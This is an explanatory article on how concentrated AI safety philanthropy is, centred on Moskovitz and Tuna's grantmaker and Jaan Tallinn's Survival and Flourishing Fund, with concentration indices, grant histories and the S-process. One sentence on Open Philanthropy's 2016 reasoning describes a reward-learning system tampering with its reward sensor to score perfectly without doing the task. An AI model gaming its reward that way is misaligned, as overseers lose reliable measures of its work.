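# Funder concentration in AI safety philanthropy and efforts to diversify it

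## Who pays for AI safety work, and how concentration is measured

AI safety, as funders use the term, is work to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes research on making AI systems behave as intended, tests for dangerous abilities, policy work, and training people to do this work. Companies and governments pay for part of it. Philanthropy pays for much of the rest, and most of that money has come from a handful of donors. The largest are Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who helped build Skype, has long been the second largest. In October 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna's grant adviser acknowledged in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that it and their foundation accounted for "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding, and asked other donors to contribute.

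Funder concentration is the degree to which a few parties supply a field's money or decide where it goes. Any measure of it depends on what counts as AI safety and what counts as a separate funder.

### The main funders

Good Ventures, the foundation Tuna and Moskovitz created in 2011, has no staff of its own. They have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 Stanford PACS interview with Tuna.

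Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, investigates applicants and recommends grants, mainly to Good Ventures but increasingly to other donors. It grew out of a joint project with the charity evaluator GiveWell. Its biography of Tuna lists her as chair of both Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. AI is only one of its causes. Stephen McAleese, who compiled grant records for *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (updated January 2025), found that about $336 million of the $2.8 billion it had given went to AI safety.

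Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which has organised grant rounds since 2019. SFF invites several outside evaluators to each round and uses software to turn their judgments into grants, a method it calls the S-process. Tallinn also gives outside these rounds. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, he reported funding $51 million in grants that year, while the two SFF rounds of 2024 totalled about $24 million, according to SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

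The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a much smaller funder, makes grants to individuals and new projects. McAleese put its median AI safety grant at $25,000, compared with $100,000 at SFF and $257,000 at Open Philanthropy.

### What goes into the total

McAleese counted research aimed at risks from advanced AI, especially existential risks, and left out work on AI's present effects on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. He then added up the grants of the major funds. Almost all of these choices are debatable, and different ones change the totals a lot.

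OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the smaller firm Conjecture all employ safety researchers. McAleese estimated that those teams would cost $32 million a year if they were nonprofits, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He multiplied the number of safety staff by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover overheads. Whether to include this spending depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how much safety work would continue without Good Ventures' money should count it, but a nonprofit looking for a second funder shouldn't, because it can't apply for that money.

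Academic funding is even harder to estimate. McAleese's best guess for academic research not funded by the usual safety funders was about $1 million a year, but his upper bound was $64 million, because much ordinary computer science, such as work on making models robust or easier to interpret, bears on safety to some degree. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce, more than the major safety funds gave in total that year, though the money was for a new public body and most nonprofits could not have drawn on it. The US National Science Foundation planned $20 million of safety grants over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy, so even public money isn't always separate from philanthropy.

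One reader of the overview recalculated the total using it and a few other sources, and got $189 million after another reader corrected the addition. A third reader objected to the definition, arguing that "AI safety" should refer to a branch of research and development, and that activism, policy and security work belong under a broader term such as "AI risk mitigation".

Even a single funder's total depends on how AI safety is defined. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $46 million in technical AI safety grants for 2024, while its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together that year. The first figure is close to Tallinn's $51 million, and the second is more than three times as large. Some of Tallinn's money also goes to causes other than AI. SFF funds work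 on engineered pandemics, for example, and the forum analysis *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigned 86% of that year's round to AI. A fair comparison has to apply the same definition to every funder, which published totals rarely allow.

### Donors, choosers and assets

Funding can be concentrated in a few donors, in a few people who choose the grants, or in a few assets in which donors hold their wealth before giving it away. A field can be diverse in one of these respects but not in another.

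SFF's 2025 round had twelve evaluators in three groups, a main track and two others for applications concerned with fairness and with freedom. Between them they recommended $34.33 million of grants. But in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* the source column beside each grant holds the same name, Jaan Tallinn. Twelve people with different views of the field chose the grants, and if Tallinn had walked away none of them would have had anything to give. (He also set how far to defer to each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts, so "twelve choosers" is a bit generous.)

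Coefficient Giving, by contrast, advises many separate donors. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, across all its causes, and its staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that dozens of other AI safety funders take their advice. Those funders make the final decisions, but an applicant who doesn't convince the staff may find that several of them have received the same unfavorable advice.

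Concentration at the asset level gets less attention. Tallinn set his five-year giving pledge in ether, a cryptocurrency, so its dollar value depends on ether's price. His minimum for 2024 was 20,000 ether at the year's lowest price of $2,100, or $42 million. He has sometimes donated cryptocurrency directly. Fortune (2020) used company filings to trace his gift of ether and bitcoin to the London company Faculty AI.

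More recently, the two main donors have both come to hold stakes in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Moskovitz invested early, and *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article that reported his stake was expected to be worth billions when the company listed in November 2026. Tallinn led Anthropic's Series A, an early round of outside investment, according to the Longterm Wiki. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, who runs the grant platform Manifund, suspects that both men are "pretty leveraged into AI". Chen gives no portfolio figures, so this is an informed guess. If he's right, a crash in AI shares would reduce both donors' wealth at the same time, however different their tastes in grants.

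### Three measures

Suppose *n* funders give amounts *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ in a year. The share of funder *i* is its amount divided by the total:

*s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ / (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ)

The simplest measure is the **largest funder's share**, the biggest of the *s*ᵢ. It gives the fraction of the money that would vanish if that funder left, and nothing about the remainder. For that, economists use the **Herfindahl-Hirschman index**, the sum of the squared shares:

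*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

*H* is the chance that two dollars picked at random came from the same funder. It equals 1 when a single funder pays for everything and 1/*n* when *n* funders give equal amounts. Since few people have a feel for squared shares, it helps to turn the index upside down and get the **effective number of funders**:

*N* = 1 / *H*

*N* is the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same index. It can differ between two fields even if the largest funder supplies half the money in both. If one other funder supplies the rest, *H* is 0.5 and *N* is 2. If fifty small donors supply 1% each, *H* is 0.255 and *N* is about 3.9. A group that loses the main funder's support has far more funders to approach in the second case.

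### A worked case: 2023

McAleese's figures for 2023 make a convenient example, now a historical one.

| Funder | AI safety grants | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46m | 57% | 0.328 |
| SFF | $30m | 37% | 0.140 |
| LTFF | $4.3m | 5% | 0.003 |
| Total | $80.3m | 100% | 0.471 |

The index is about 0.47, so the effective number of funders is 1/0.471, or 2.1. Two of the three funders account for almost all of the index, and one of them is one and a half times as large as the other. The third, LTFF, has little effect because squaring makes small shares tiny. For the same reason, new small donors change the result slowly. A hundred people giving $100,000 each would have raised the effective number only to 2.7.

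Even the three funders were not fully separate. LTFF received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and granted a total of $6.67 million, about two thirds of it for AI safety by McAleese's estimate. Adding up the funders' published totals counts the transferred money twice, once when Open Philanthropy pays LTFF and again when LTFF pays a researcher. McAleese avoided this in his chart by subtracting the transfers from Open Philanthropy's figures. This corrects the total but credits the money to LTFF, which chose the grants, although it came from Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth.

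Counting by donor means attributing regranted money to whoever originally gave it. If Open Philanthropy funded roughly 46% of LTFF's AI grants, the same fraction as of LTFF's grants overall, then about $2 million of the $4.3 million should count as Open Philanthropy's. The largest share then rises to 60%, the index rises to 0.50, and the effective number of donors falls to 2.0. The change is small only because LTFF was small. Counting a large regrantor (someone who gives away another party's money at their own discretion) as a separate donor could make one donor look like two.

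Other choices change the result more. SFF announced $21 million and $21.29 million for its two 2023 rounds, the second including $9.62 million organised by a sister programme, Lightspeed Grants. The total of $42.3 million is well above McAleese's $30 million, and grants outside AI probably explain much of the gap. Using the full amount lowers Open Philanthropy's share to just under 50% but raises the effective number only from 2.1 to 2.2. Including company research has a bigger effect. Adding the $32 million, split equally among the four firms for illustration, lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 41% and raises the effective number to 3.8.

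"About two funders" is a fair description of safety philanthropy in 2023, but it leaves out others who paid for safety research. Any single-year figure is also rough, because Open Philanthropy often commits several years of money at once, which inflates its share in the year of the award and deflates it afterwards. In 2021, for example, it granted $11 million, intended to last five years, to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The sums in 2025 and 2026 were several times larger, so the shares for those years need to be recalculated.

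### What concentration might do

A field with one dominant funder may move faster. Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. It also said it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute. A big funder can also afford specialists that a dozen small foundations could not each employ, and because it receives so many of the field's proposals, it can more easily notice gaps and duplicated work. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she was struck by how much more donors can do when they coordinate.

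Relying on one dominant donor carries three risks. If the donor loses money or interest, most of the field's income can disappear at once. This happened on a smaller scale when the FTX Future Fund closed within a year of opening, after the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt in November 2022. One team's blind spot can also become the whole field's. Open Philanthropy admitted in 2025 that it had been slow to see that better AI models were raising the value of technical safety research, and said it was glad that a smaller, independent fund had already been paying for some. Finally, a group that gets most of its budget from one funder has a reason to avoid annoying that funder, even if the funder never asks for anything. Open Philanthropy has said that many of its top grantees wanted less than half of their funding to come from any single source.

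## 2015 to 2021: Open Philanthropy becomes the main funder

In 2014 nearly all AI safety work took place at two institutions. The Future of Humanity Institute was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was a nonprofit that did technical research and relied on a few individual donors. In February 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) estimated that the two institutions had together spent $1.75 million in 2014.

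Elon Musk made the first large gift, giving $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. FLI used the money for a research competition, to which Open Philanthropy also contributed. The field's spending roughly doubled in 2015 and again in 2016, when it reached $6.56 million. CEA forecast $9.09 million for 2017, but the forecast was rough (a chart heading in the same article gives $10.5 million) and included about $2.1 million for safety researchers at companies, leaving only about $7 million for academic and nonprofit work.

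Musk did not become a regular funder after his gift. CEA warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when the FLI grants would run out, though FLI had just announced a second round. By then Musk had turned to OpenAI, at the time a nonprofit research lab. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the organization knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

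Coefficient Giving's 2026 statement that it had "jumpstarted" the field from 2015 slightly overstates its role. CEA attributed most of the growth in 2015 to MIRI and companies, and found that most academic money in 2016 came through FLI, whose grant programme Musk had mostly paid for. Open Philanthropy stood out because it kept giving after Musk moved on.

### Why Open Philanthropy chose AI

Open Philanthropy judged causes by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (whether more money or effort would help). It had looked at AI in an early "shallow investigation", and in 2016 Karnofsky made the full case for a major commitment.

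On importance, he argued that AI might bring a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of this happening within 20 years at 10% or more, though he was highly confident only that it was above 1%. Such AI could do enormous damage through misuse or accident. Even after discounting heavily for the chance that none of this would happen soon, he thought the stakes were higher than in any US policy cause Open Philanthropy had considered.

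On neglectedness, he saw plenty of money for AI research in general but very little for reducing its risks. The few groups working on risk had little contact with mainstream AI researchers. He admitted that the well-funded AI labs might do all the useful work themselves, which would make Open Philanthropy's grants unnecessary.

Tractability had long been his main doubt. He used to think that AI methods would change so much before the dangerous systems arrived that early research would be useless. That argument is weaker if the systems might arrive within 20 years. He had also come across technical problems that people could start on immediately, such as how to stop a system that learns from rewards from tampering with the sensor that records them to get a perfect score without doing the task. Even if the early research produced nothing useful, it would help train people who could do better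 work later.

Karnofsky expected to find few projects ready for funding in 2016, so the main commitment that year was senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. He also worried that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, might be reinforcing one another's views. To test this, his team sought out sceptics and people it didn't know. It asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers and got 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, but a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

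### Why a neglected cause gets a dominant funder

Open Philanthropy described its general approach, "hits-based giving", in a 2016 essay. It aimed to maximise expected value, meaning the good each outcome would do multiplied by its probability. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. A funder that accepts this will back projects that are more than 90% likely to fail, as long as the successes are big enough to make up for the failures.

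The essay also gave rules for finding such projects, some of which lead fairly directly to concentration. A funder that looks for causes other donors ignore will usually be one of the largest donors in any cause it picks. Open Philanthropy also hesitated to make grants that seemed a natural fit for another funder, so its grantees tended to be groups with few alternatives. And it wanted few people making decisions, because it thought compromise among many people rarely produces an outstanding bet. At the time, Karnofsky and Cari Tuna had to approve each grant, and Open Philanthropy planned in the long term to defer to whichever staff member knew the cause best.

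This explains why Open Philanthropy started with a large share of the funding, but not why it kept one. If other large donors had arrived, AI safety would have become less neglected and therefore, by Open Philanthropy's own criteria, less attractive for further funding.

Other donors may have stayed away because the same reasoning works against a second donor. According to the essay, when a grant would suit another funder, that funder has often either already planned to make it or turned it down for good reason. A donor who applied this to a field where Open Philanthropy had specialist staff might well have concluded that the good projects were taken. It is hard to know how many donors reasoned this way.

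### The grants that set the pattern

The main early grants varied enormously in size:

| Grantee | Date | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | August 2016 | $5.56m | 5 years | $1.1m |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30m | 3 years | $10m |
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3.75m | 3 years | $1.25m |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | January 2019 | $55m | 5 years | $11m |
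| Stanford University, education on catastrophic risks | December 2019 | $0.25m | not stated | not stated |

The Berkeley grant is the clearest example of how neglect of the field led it to depend on Open Philanthropy. Stuart Russell, a co-author of a standard AI textbook, wanted to start an academic centre for AI safety. He had about $2.1 million from three sources, including $340,000 from FLI, but most of it was already committed, and the largest part was spread over ten years. He had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the result, because those grants were very competitive and the decision was months away. It knew of no other funder likely to provide substantial support in the near future.

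Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year, so the grant's yearly average would have covered 56% to 74% of that. Open Philanthropy saw a 50% chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists the January 2021 renewal at $11.96 million over five years, more than twice the original grant.

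OpenAI was a very different grantee because it had other backers and spent most of its effort on advancing AI. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it made the $30 million grant mainly for the partnership that came with it. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director oversaw its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and push for alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI came early, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on risk.

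The OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant. The hits-based essay had already defended funding people close to the staff, on the grounds that excluding them would rule out some of the best ideas. It proposed safeguards, such as telling decision-makers about every relevant connection and asking staff without such connections for their views. In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI announcement, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with its partner organisations. Outsiders could then no longer tell from its write-ups which grants involved such ties, which was a problem in later disputes over conflicts of interest.

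Benjamin Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI had little need for the money but gained the endorsement of a funder known for taking AI risk seriously. An unnamed respondent in the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* agreed at least that OpenAI wasn't desperate for funds. According to the respondent, Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, was relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy joined, and Karnofsky used his seat to get the leadership to spend time on safety and governance. The respondent also said it was hard to establish what would have happened without Karnofsky. That seems right, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the grant was worth the money.

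The grant also makes funder concentration harder to measure. At $10 million a year, it was larger than CEA's forecast for the entire field's spending in 2017. But it was general support for a lab whose main business was building more capable AI, so counting all of it as safety funding would make Open Philanthropy look more dominant than it was.

The Georgetown grant extended the pattern to policy. It funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank set up to advise the US government on AI and national security. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* credited the $55 million grant with creating the country's biggest centre of its kind.

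Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists risks including attracting regulation too early and losing Matheny, whose departure would have led the funder to reconsider its support. CSET's founding team also included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst. Two further grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.92 million, brought the total to $101.9 million. A single funder, relying on its judgment of one director and his team, had thus created what Georgetown described as the largest American centre for AI policy.

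The Stanford grant was far smaller. Coefficient Giving's 2026 letter describes it as the first grant to what became MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. MATS began with five fellows and now takes about 100 at a time. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*, the $250,000 was for two teachers of a course called "Preventing Human Extinction", who planned to use it for student research and a speaker series. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* records another $1.5 million for the same teachers in January 2021. The first money for MATS itself seems to have come in November 2021, when Open Philanthropy made three grants totalling $195,000. It then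 gave about $1 million for the second cohort.

So the 2019 grant paid for the setting in which MATS later started, and nobody had to foresee MATS to make the grant. It's a decent example of hits-based giving, but Coefficient Giving picked it in hindsight. A fair test of the method would also include the small grants from those years that led nowhere.

### How much of a group's budget to pay

Open Philanthropy knew early on that it could end up providing too much of a grantee's income. When it announced the OpenAI grant, it said it was "often hesitant" to supply too high a proportion of any organisation's funding. It was comfortable with its share of the funding for OpenAI, which had other income, but less comfortable with its share for its earlier AI grantees.

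This concern is hard to reconcile with the search for neglected work. Groups that nobody else will fund are highly neglected but depend on a single funder, whereas OpenAI was more independent and less neglected. Open Philanthropy could have avoided providing large shares of its grantees' budgets by choosing groups that already had other donors, but those groups needed its money least.

Open Philanthropy first funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2016, with a $500,000 grant, despite "strong reservations" about its research. In October 2017 it granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of the institute's annual budget, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. At $1.25 million a year, that implies a budget of roughly $2.5 million.

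Some people believed that Open Philanthropy would never pay more than half of any group's costs. Karnofsky later said there was no such rule and described the limit as "nervousness". He said Open Philanthropy supplied more than half the income of many groups in the effective altruism community, and sometimes as much as 95%. He disliked this, partly because a group with one funder answers to nobody else.

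Sometimes the staff calculated a "fair share" instead. They estimated how much money was available from all the donors who might support a group, worked out Open Philanthropy's fraction of it, and paid that fraction of the group's budget, often about two thirds.

A rule like this keeps Open Philanthropy's share of a group's budget from exceeding its share of the money available from the group's potential donors, but it can't make the funding more diverse. If Open Philanthropy has two thirds of the available money, every group funded this way gets two thirds of its income from Open Philanthropy. The rule also depends on other donors paying the rest. Otherwise, the group has to shrink or Open Philanthropy has to exceed its share.

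If Open Philanthropy applied the rule strictly, each dollar from other donors would also allow it to give two more. Karnofsky thought each outside dollar actually led Open Philanthropy to give less than one extra dollar, which suggests that the staff applied the rule loosely.

### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

Cryptocurrency was the most obvious source of new money. When prices rose in 2017, several people who had become rich from it gave to MIRI, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, and Jaan Tallinn began funding a grants programme at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Gifts in 2021 were much larger. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency worth about $665 million and gave MIRI $4 million. An anonymous donor gave MIRI another $15.6 million.

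The two cryptocurrency gifts gave MIRI much less reason to worry about its main funder's opinion. They came to $19.6 million in a single year, while Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $14.6 million in general support since 2016. That total includes $2.65 million from *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* and $7.7 million from *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2020)*.

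Other groups gained little from this because MIRI spends its money on its own work. They also couldn't apply to the anonymous donor because they didn't know who it was.

Buterin's gift to FLI was large enough to have supported a major grantmaker. Some of FLI's money reached outside researchers, including doctoral students and postdocs through a fellowship in his name. But FLI also had its own programmes to run, and a large gift doesn't by itself give a nonprofit the staff to assess hundreds of applicants. The gift also didn't commit Buterin to giving again. A small research group trying to cover the next year's salaries needed a funder that would read its application and might renew the grant, and for most such groups that was still Open Philanthropy.

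The usual measures of concentration don't account for whether groups in the field can get a funder's money. In 2021, Open Philanthropy made three grants to CSET and the Berkeley centre, totalling $58.9 million. If a count for that year includes only those grants and Buterin's gift to FLI, Buterin's share is 92% and the effective number of funders is about 1.2. By these measures he was the dominant funder of AI safety that year, although most groups in the field had no way of getting any of his gift.

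## 2019 onwards: Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Groups that wanted a large funder other than Open Philanthropy that would read their applications could turn to Jaan Tallinn. Although he has invested in AI companies, he wants much tighter limits on what they can build. In December 2026 he warned that humanity could go extinct within a few years unless governments regulate AI, according to International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026). He also called for a moratorium on developing the most capable ("frontier") models.

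Tallinn publishes a list of priorities for his giving. Many are ways to restrain AI: certificates for data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling rules, committees with a veto, and off-switches. He also wants to fund constructive work, such as AI that supports human thinking or improves healthcare, safety specifications for AI systems, and controls built into hardware. These priorities guide SFF's evaluators but don't bind them. The grants directory Granted AI repeats SFF's statement that evaluators sometimes support applications in other areas.

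The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran its first grant round at the end of 2019 and had several donors in its early rounds. Its *SFF-2020-H1 S-process recommendations announcement* lists the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and SFF itself alongside Tallinn, and McCaleb also took part in the second round of 2021. By 2024 Tallinn was the only donor left.

The yearly totals below are sums of the rounds the Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced. They include grants outside AI, and the 2023 total also includes Lightspeed Grants.

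| Year | Rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | $2.0m |
| 2020 | 2 | $5.4m |
| 2021 | 2 | $19.4m |
| 2022 | 2 | $18.1m |
| 2023 | 2 | $42.3m |
| 2024 | 2 | $24.0m |
| 2025 | 1 | $34.9m |
| 2026 (planned) | 4 | $20m to $40m |

The rounds up to the end of 2025 totaled about $146 million. Every round from the second half of 2022 to 2025 exceeded SFF's advance estimate, sometimes by a lot. The estimate for 2025 was $10 million to $20 million. So the plan for 2026 may be a poor guide to what Tallinn actually spends. SFF expected to announce the results of its main 2026 round in September and those of the other three by the end of November.

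### How the S-process works

The S in "S-process" stands for "simulation". Tallinn begins the process by choosing the evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was a recommender in the second round of 2021 and published a detailed account of it. According to Mowshowitz, Tallinn invited candidates he thought would do the job well, then picked the final group using a few rules of thumb and some randomness, aiming for a variety of views and a mix of new and returning people.

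The recommenders look through the applications and declare any conflicts of interest. A recommender with a conflict can answer questions about the group concerned but can't give it money.

Each recommender then draws a value curve for every applicant. The curve gives the good that the next dollar would do, which falls as the applicant receives more. In 2021 recommenders set each curve with three controls: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which further money would be useless, and how much the line bends between those two points. If the line doesn't bend, the value of the next dollar is

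*v*(*x*) = *v*₀ × (1 − *x*/*L*)

where *v*₀ is the value of the first dollar, *x* is the amount the applicant has received so far, and *L* is the last useful dollar. Suppose a recommender gives a group a first-dollar value of 8 and thinks it could use up to $200,000. Once the group has $100,000, the next dollar is worth 4.

The 2021 list of applicants also included an imaginary one called "hold", which stood for keeping the money until a later round. A recommender who thought the remaining applicants weren't good enough could rate "hold" above them.

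Next, the recommenders meet to argue about their ratings. The software picks out the largest disagreements, and the recommenders vote on which ones to discuss. They can keep changing their curves until late in the final meeting.

Tallinn also draws a curve for each recommender, showing how much he values the next dollar that recommender gets to direct. The software uses these curves to set the recommenders' budgets. In 2021 the largest budget was about twice the smallest, excluding money that recommenders put into "hold".

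The software then takes turns on the recommenders' behalf, giving away $1,000 from one recommender's budget each time, until the budgets run out. Each $1,000 goes to the applicant for whom that recommender thinks the next dollar would do most good, given what the applicant has already received from everyone. Because the software has all the curves, Tallinn can change how much he trusts a recommender and immediately see how the grants would change. He can also adjust the final amounts and make grants that the process didn't endorse.

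### A worked example

Suppose recommenders A and B have $60,000 each and there are three applicants, C, P and Q. Both recommenders give C a first-dollar value of 5. A gives P a 9 and Q a zero, and B does the reverse. Every curve that starts above zero falls in a straight line to zero at $100,000.

A's first turns all go to P. After about $44,400, the next dollar to P is worth 5, the same as the first dollar to C. From then on A divides the money between P and C so that their values stay level. B does the same with Q and C. If P and Q each end up with *p* thousand dollars and C with *c* thousand, two conditions hold:

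9 × (1 − *p*/100) = 5 × (1 − *c*/100)

2*p* + *c* = 120

The first equation makes the next dollar equally valuable at P and C, and the second uses up both budgets. The solution is *p* ≈ 52.6 and *c* ≈ 14.7.

SFF could instead average the two recommenders' curves and use the result to allocate the whole $120,000. P's first-dollar value would fall to 4.5 because B rated it zero, and Q's would fall to 4.5 because A rated it zero. C would stay at 5 and become the top choice.

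| Method | P | Q | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | $52,600 | $52,600 | $14,700 |
| Averaging | $37,900 | $37,900 | $44,100 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) deliberately has its recommenders take turns rather than averaging their views, which would favour projects that everybody quite likes. Its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the design favours applications that at least one recommender is excited to fund over those that excite every recommender.

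Whether this is wise depends mostly on why B gave P a zero. If B knows nothing about P's field, A's opinion is the better guide, and averaging would count B's ignorance against P. But if B has looked closely and found that P's work is useless, taking turns wastes good information. Even if B thinks P is doing harm, B has no veto and can only try to persuade A in the meetings or hope that Tallinn steps in at the end.

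Taking turns also has a less obvious drawback. The total good a recommender sees in a set of grants is the area under that recommender's curves, up to the amounts granted. By A's curves, the averaged result is about 7.5% better than taking turns, and the same is true by B's. Each of them would like C to have more money but would prefer the other to provide it. This is a free-rider problem. When A decides whether to give C another $1,000, A doesn't count the benefit that B sees in the gift.

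### What different recommenders fund

By 2024 SFF was using parts of both methods. It added a simulated participant, the "synthetic mean recommender", whose curves were the average of everyone else's. It also assigned six of the twelve human recommenders to the Main Track, three to the Freedom Track, to look for ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and three to the Fairness Track, to look for ways AI could help people with little power.

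The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) reports a total of $19.86 million, made up of $19.01 million in recommendations and $0.85 million that SFF had already paid out in faster grants.

| Source of recommendation | Amount | Examples of groups with no other source |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $11.78m | MATS ($639,000), Palisade Research ($586,000) |
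| Freedom Track | $3.29m | Topos Institute ($213,000), AI Policy Institute ($142,000) |
| Fairness Track | $2.26m | Emma Pierson's work at Berkeley ($365,000), Brown University's AI Governance Lab ($326,000) |
| Synthetic mean | $1.69m | The Future Society ($97,000), Pour Demain ($70,000) |

Like C in the example, The Future Society and Pour Demain had enough general support to do well on the average, but no track would fund them. Giving the simulated recommender about 9% of the money therefore slightly offset what the turns leave out.

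The Fairness Track made the biggest difference to who got funded. About 93% of its money went to groups that received nothing from the Main or Freedom Tracks, many of them university labs. The figure for the Freedom Track was about 55%. All three tracks could fund any eligible application, so the Main Track recommenders could have supported Pierson or the Brown lab. They may have thought the applications were weak, or they may have expected the Fairness Track to pay, which would be free-riding again. Either way, the list of grantees would have been narrower if SFF had run only the Main Track.

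The size of each track's budget matters as much as having the track. In 2025, three of SFF's twelve recommenders, including Mowshowitz, served on the Freedom Track. They directed $13.99 million, about two fifths of the total, although SFF had expected $2 million to $4 million. The six Main Track recommenders directed only slightly more, $14.97 million. The Fairness Track recommenders directed $1.8 million, about 5% of the total and below the low end of SFF's estimate.

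It also makes an applicant's income hard to predict. MIRI was recommended for $54,000 in 2024 and $1.6 million in 2025, with $1.56 million of the latter coming from the Freedom Track recommenders. MIRI's plans and its request may have changed between the two rounds, but the change in some of the recommenders probably also contributed to the increase.

### Complaints from a recommender

Mowshowitz thought the recommenders in the 2021 round, which gave out $9.6 million, were honest and hard-working, but he saw problems in the incentives for applicants and in the recommenders' shared assumptions. He is not neutral, since he has deep disagreements with effective altruism, and he was open about this. His points about how the process worked don't depend on those disagreements.

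One problem was that applicants gained by asking for more. For example, a recommender might value the first dollar to each of two groups equally, at 5. One group could use up to $100,000 and the other says it could use $400,000. If the recommender stops giving when the next dollar is worth 2.5, the first group gets $50,000 and the second gets $200,000.

The recommenders also had a reason to exaggerate. If someone wanted a group to get $200,000 and set that as the last useful dollar, the curve would reach zero there and the money would stop earlier. Setting it at $400,000 made a $200,000 grant much more likely. Mowshowitz worried too that a group with more money than it needs feels pressure to spend it, because unspent money makes the next request harder to justify. Over time, this rewards groups for growing and gives them little reason to stay small or to close when their work is done.

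The abundance of money in 2021 made the effect worse. Mowshowitz believed that any recommender in charge of the whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it. An applicant therefore often had only to persuade one person that a grant was better than doing nothing, and the amount then depended heavily on how much the applicant could plausibly spend.

The process also helped insiders. Recommenders had limited time for each application, so they relied on reputation and on what they had heard from people they knew. A vague worry about competence could greatly hurt an applicant's chances. Outsiders were less likely to know how the process worked or to describe their plans in terms that recommenders already accepted. More than half of the money went to groups with explicit effective altruist branding in the titles of their applications, although SFF has no formal connection to the movement.

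Mowshowitz thought most of his fellow recommenders reasoned much like effective altruists, whether or not they called themselves that. One other person shared many of his doubts. The two changed some decisions but mostly failed to get their main points across.

This is the most serious of his complaints, because the S-process can only protect minority opinions that at least one recommender holds. If all the recommenders draw the same curves, taking turns produces the same grants as averaging, so the software doesn't widen the range of work that gets funded.

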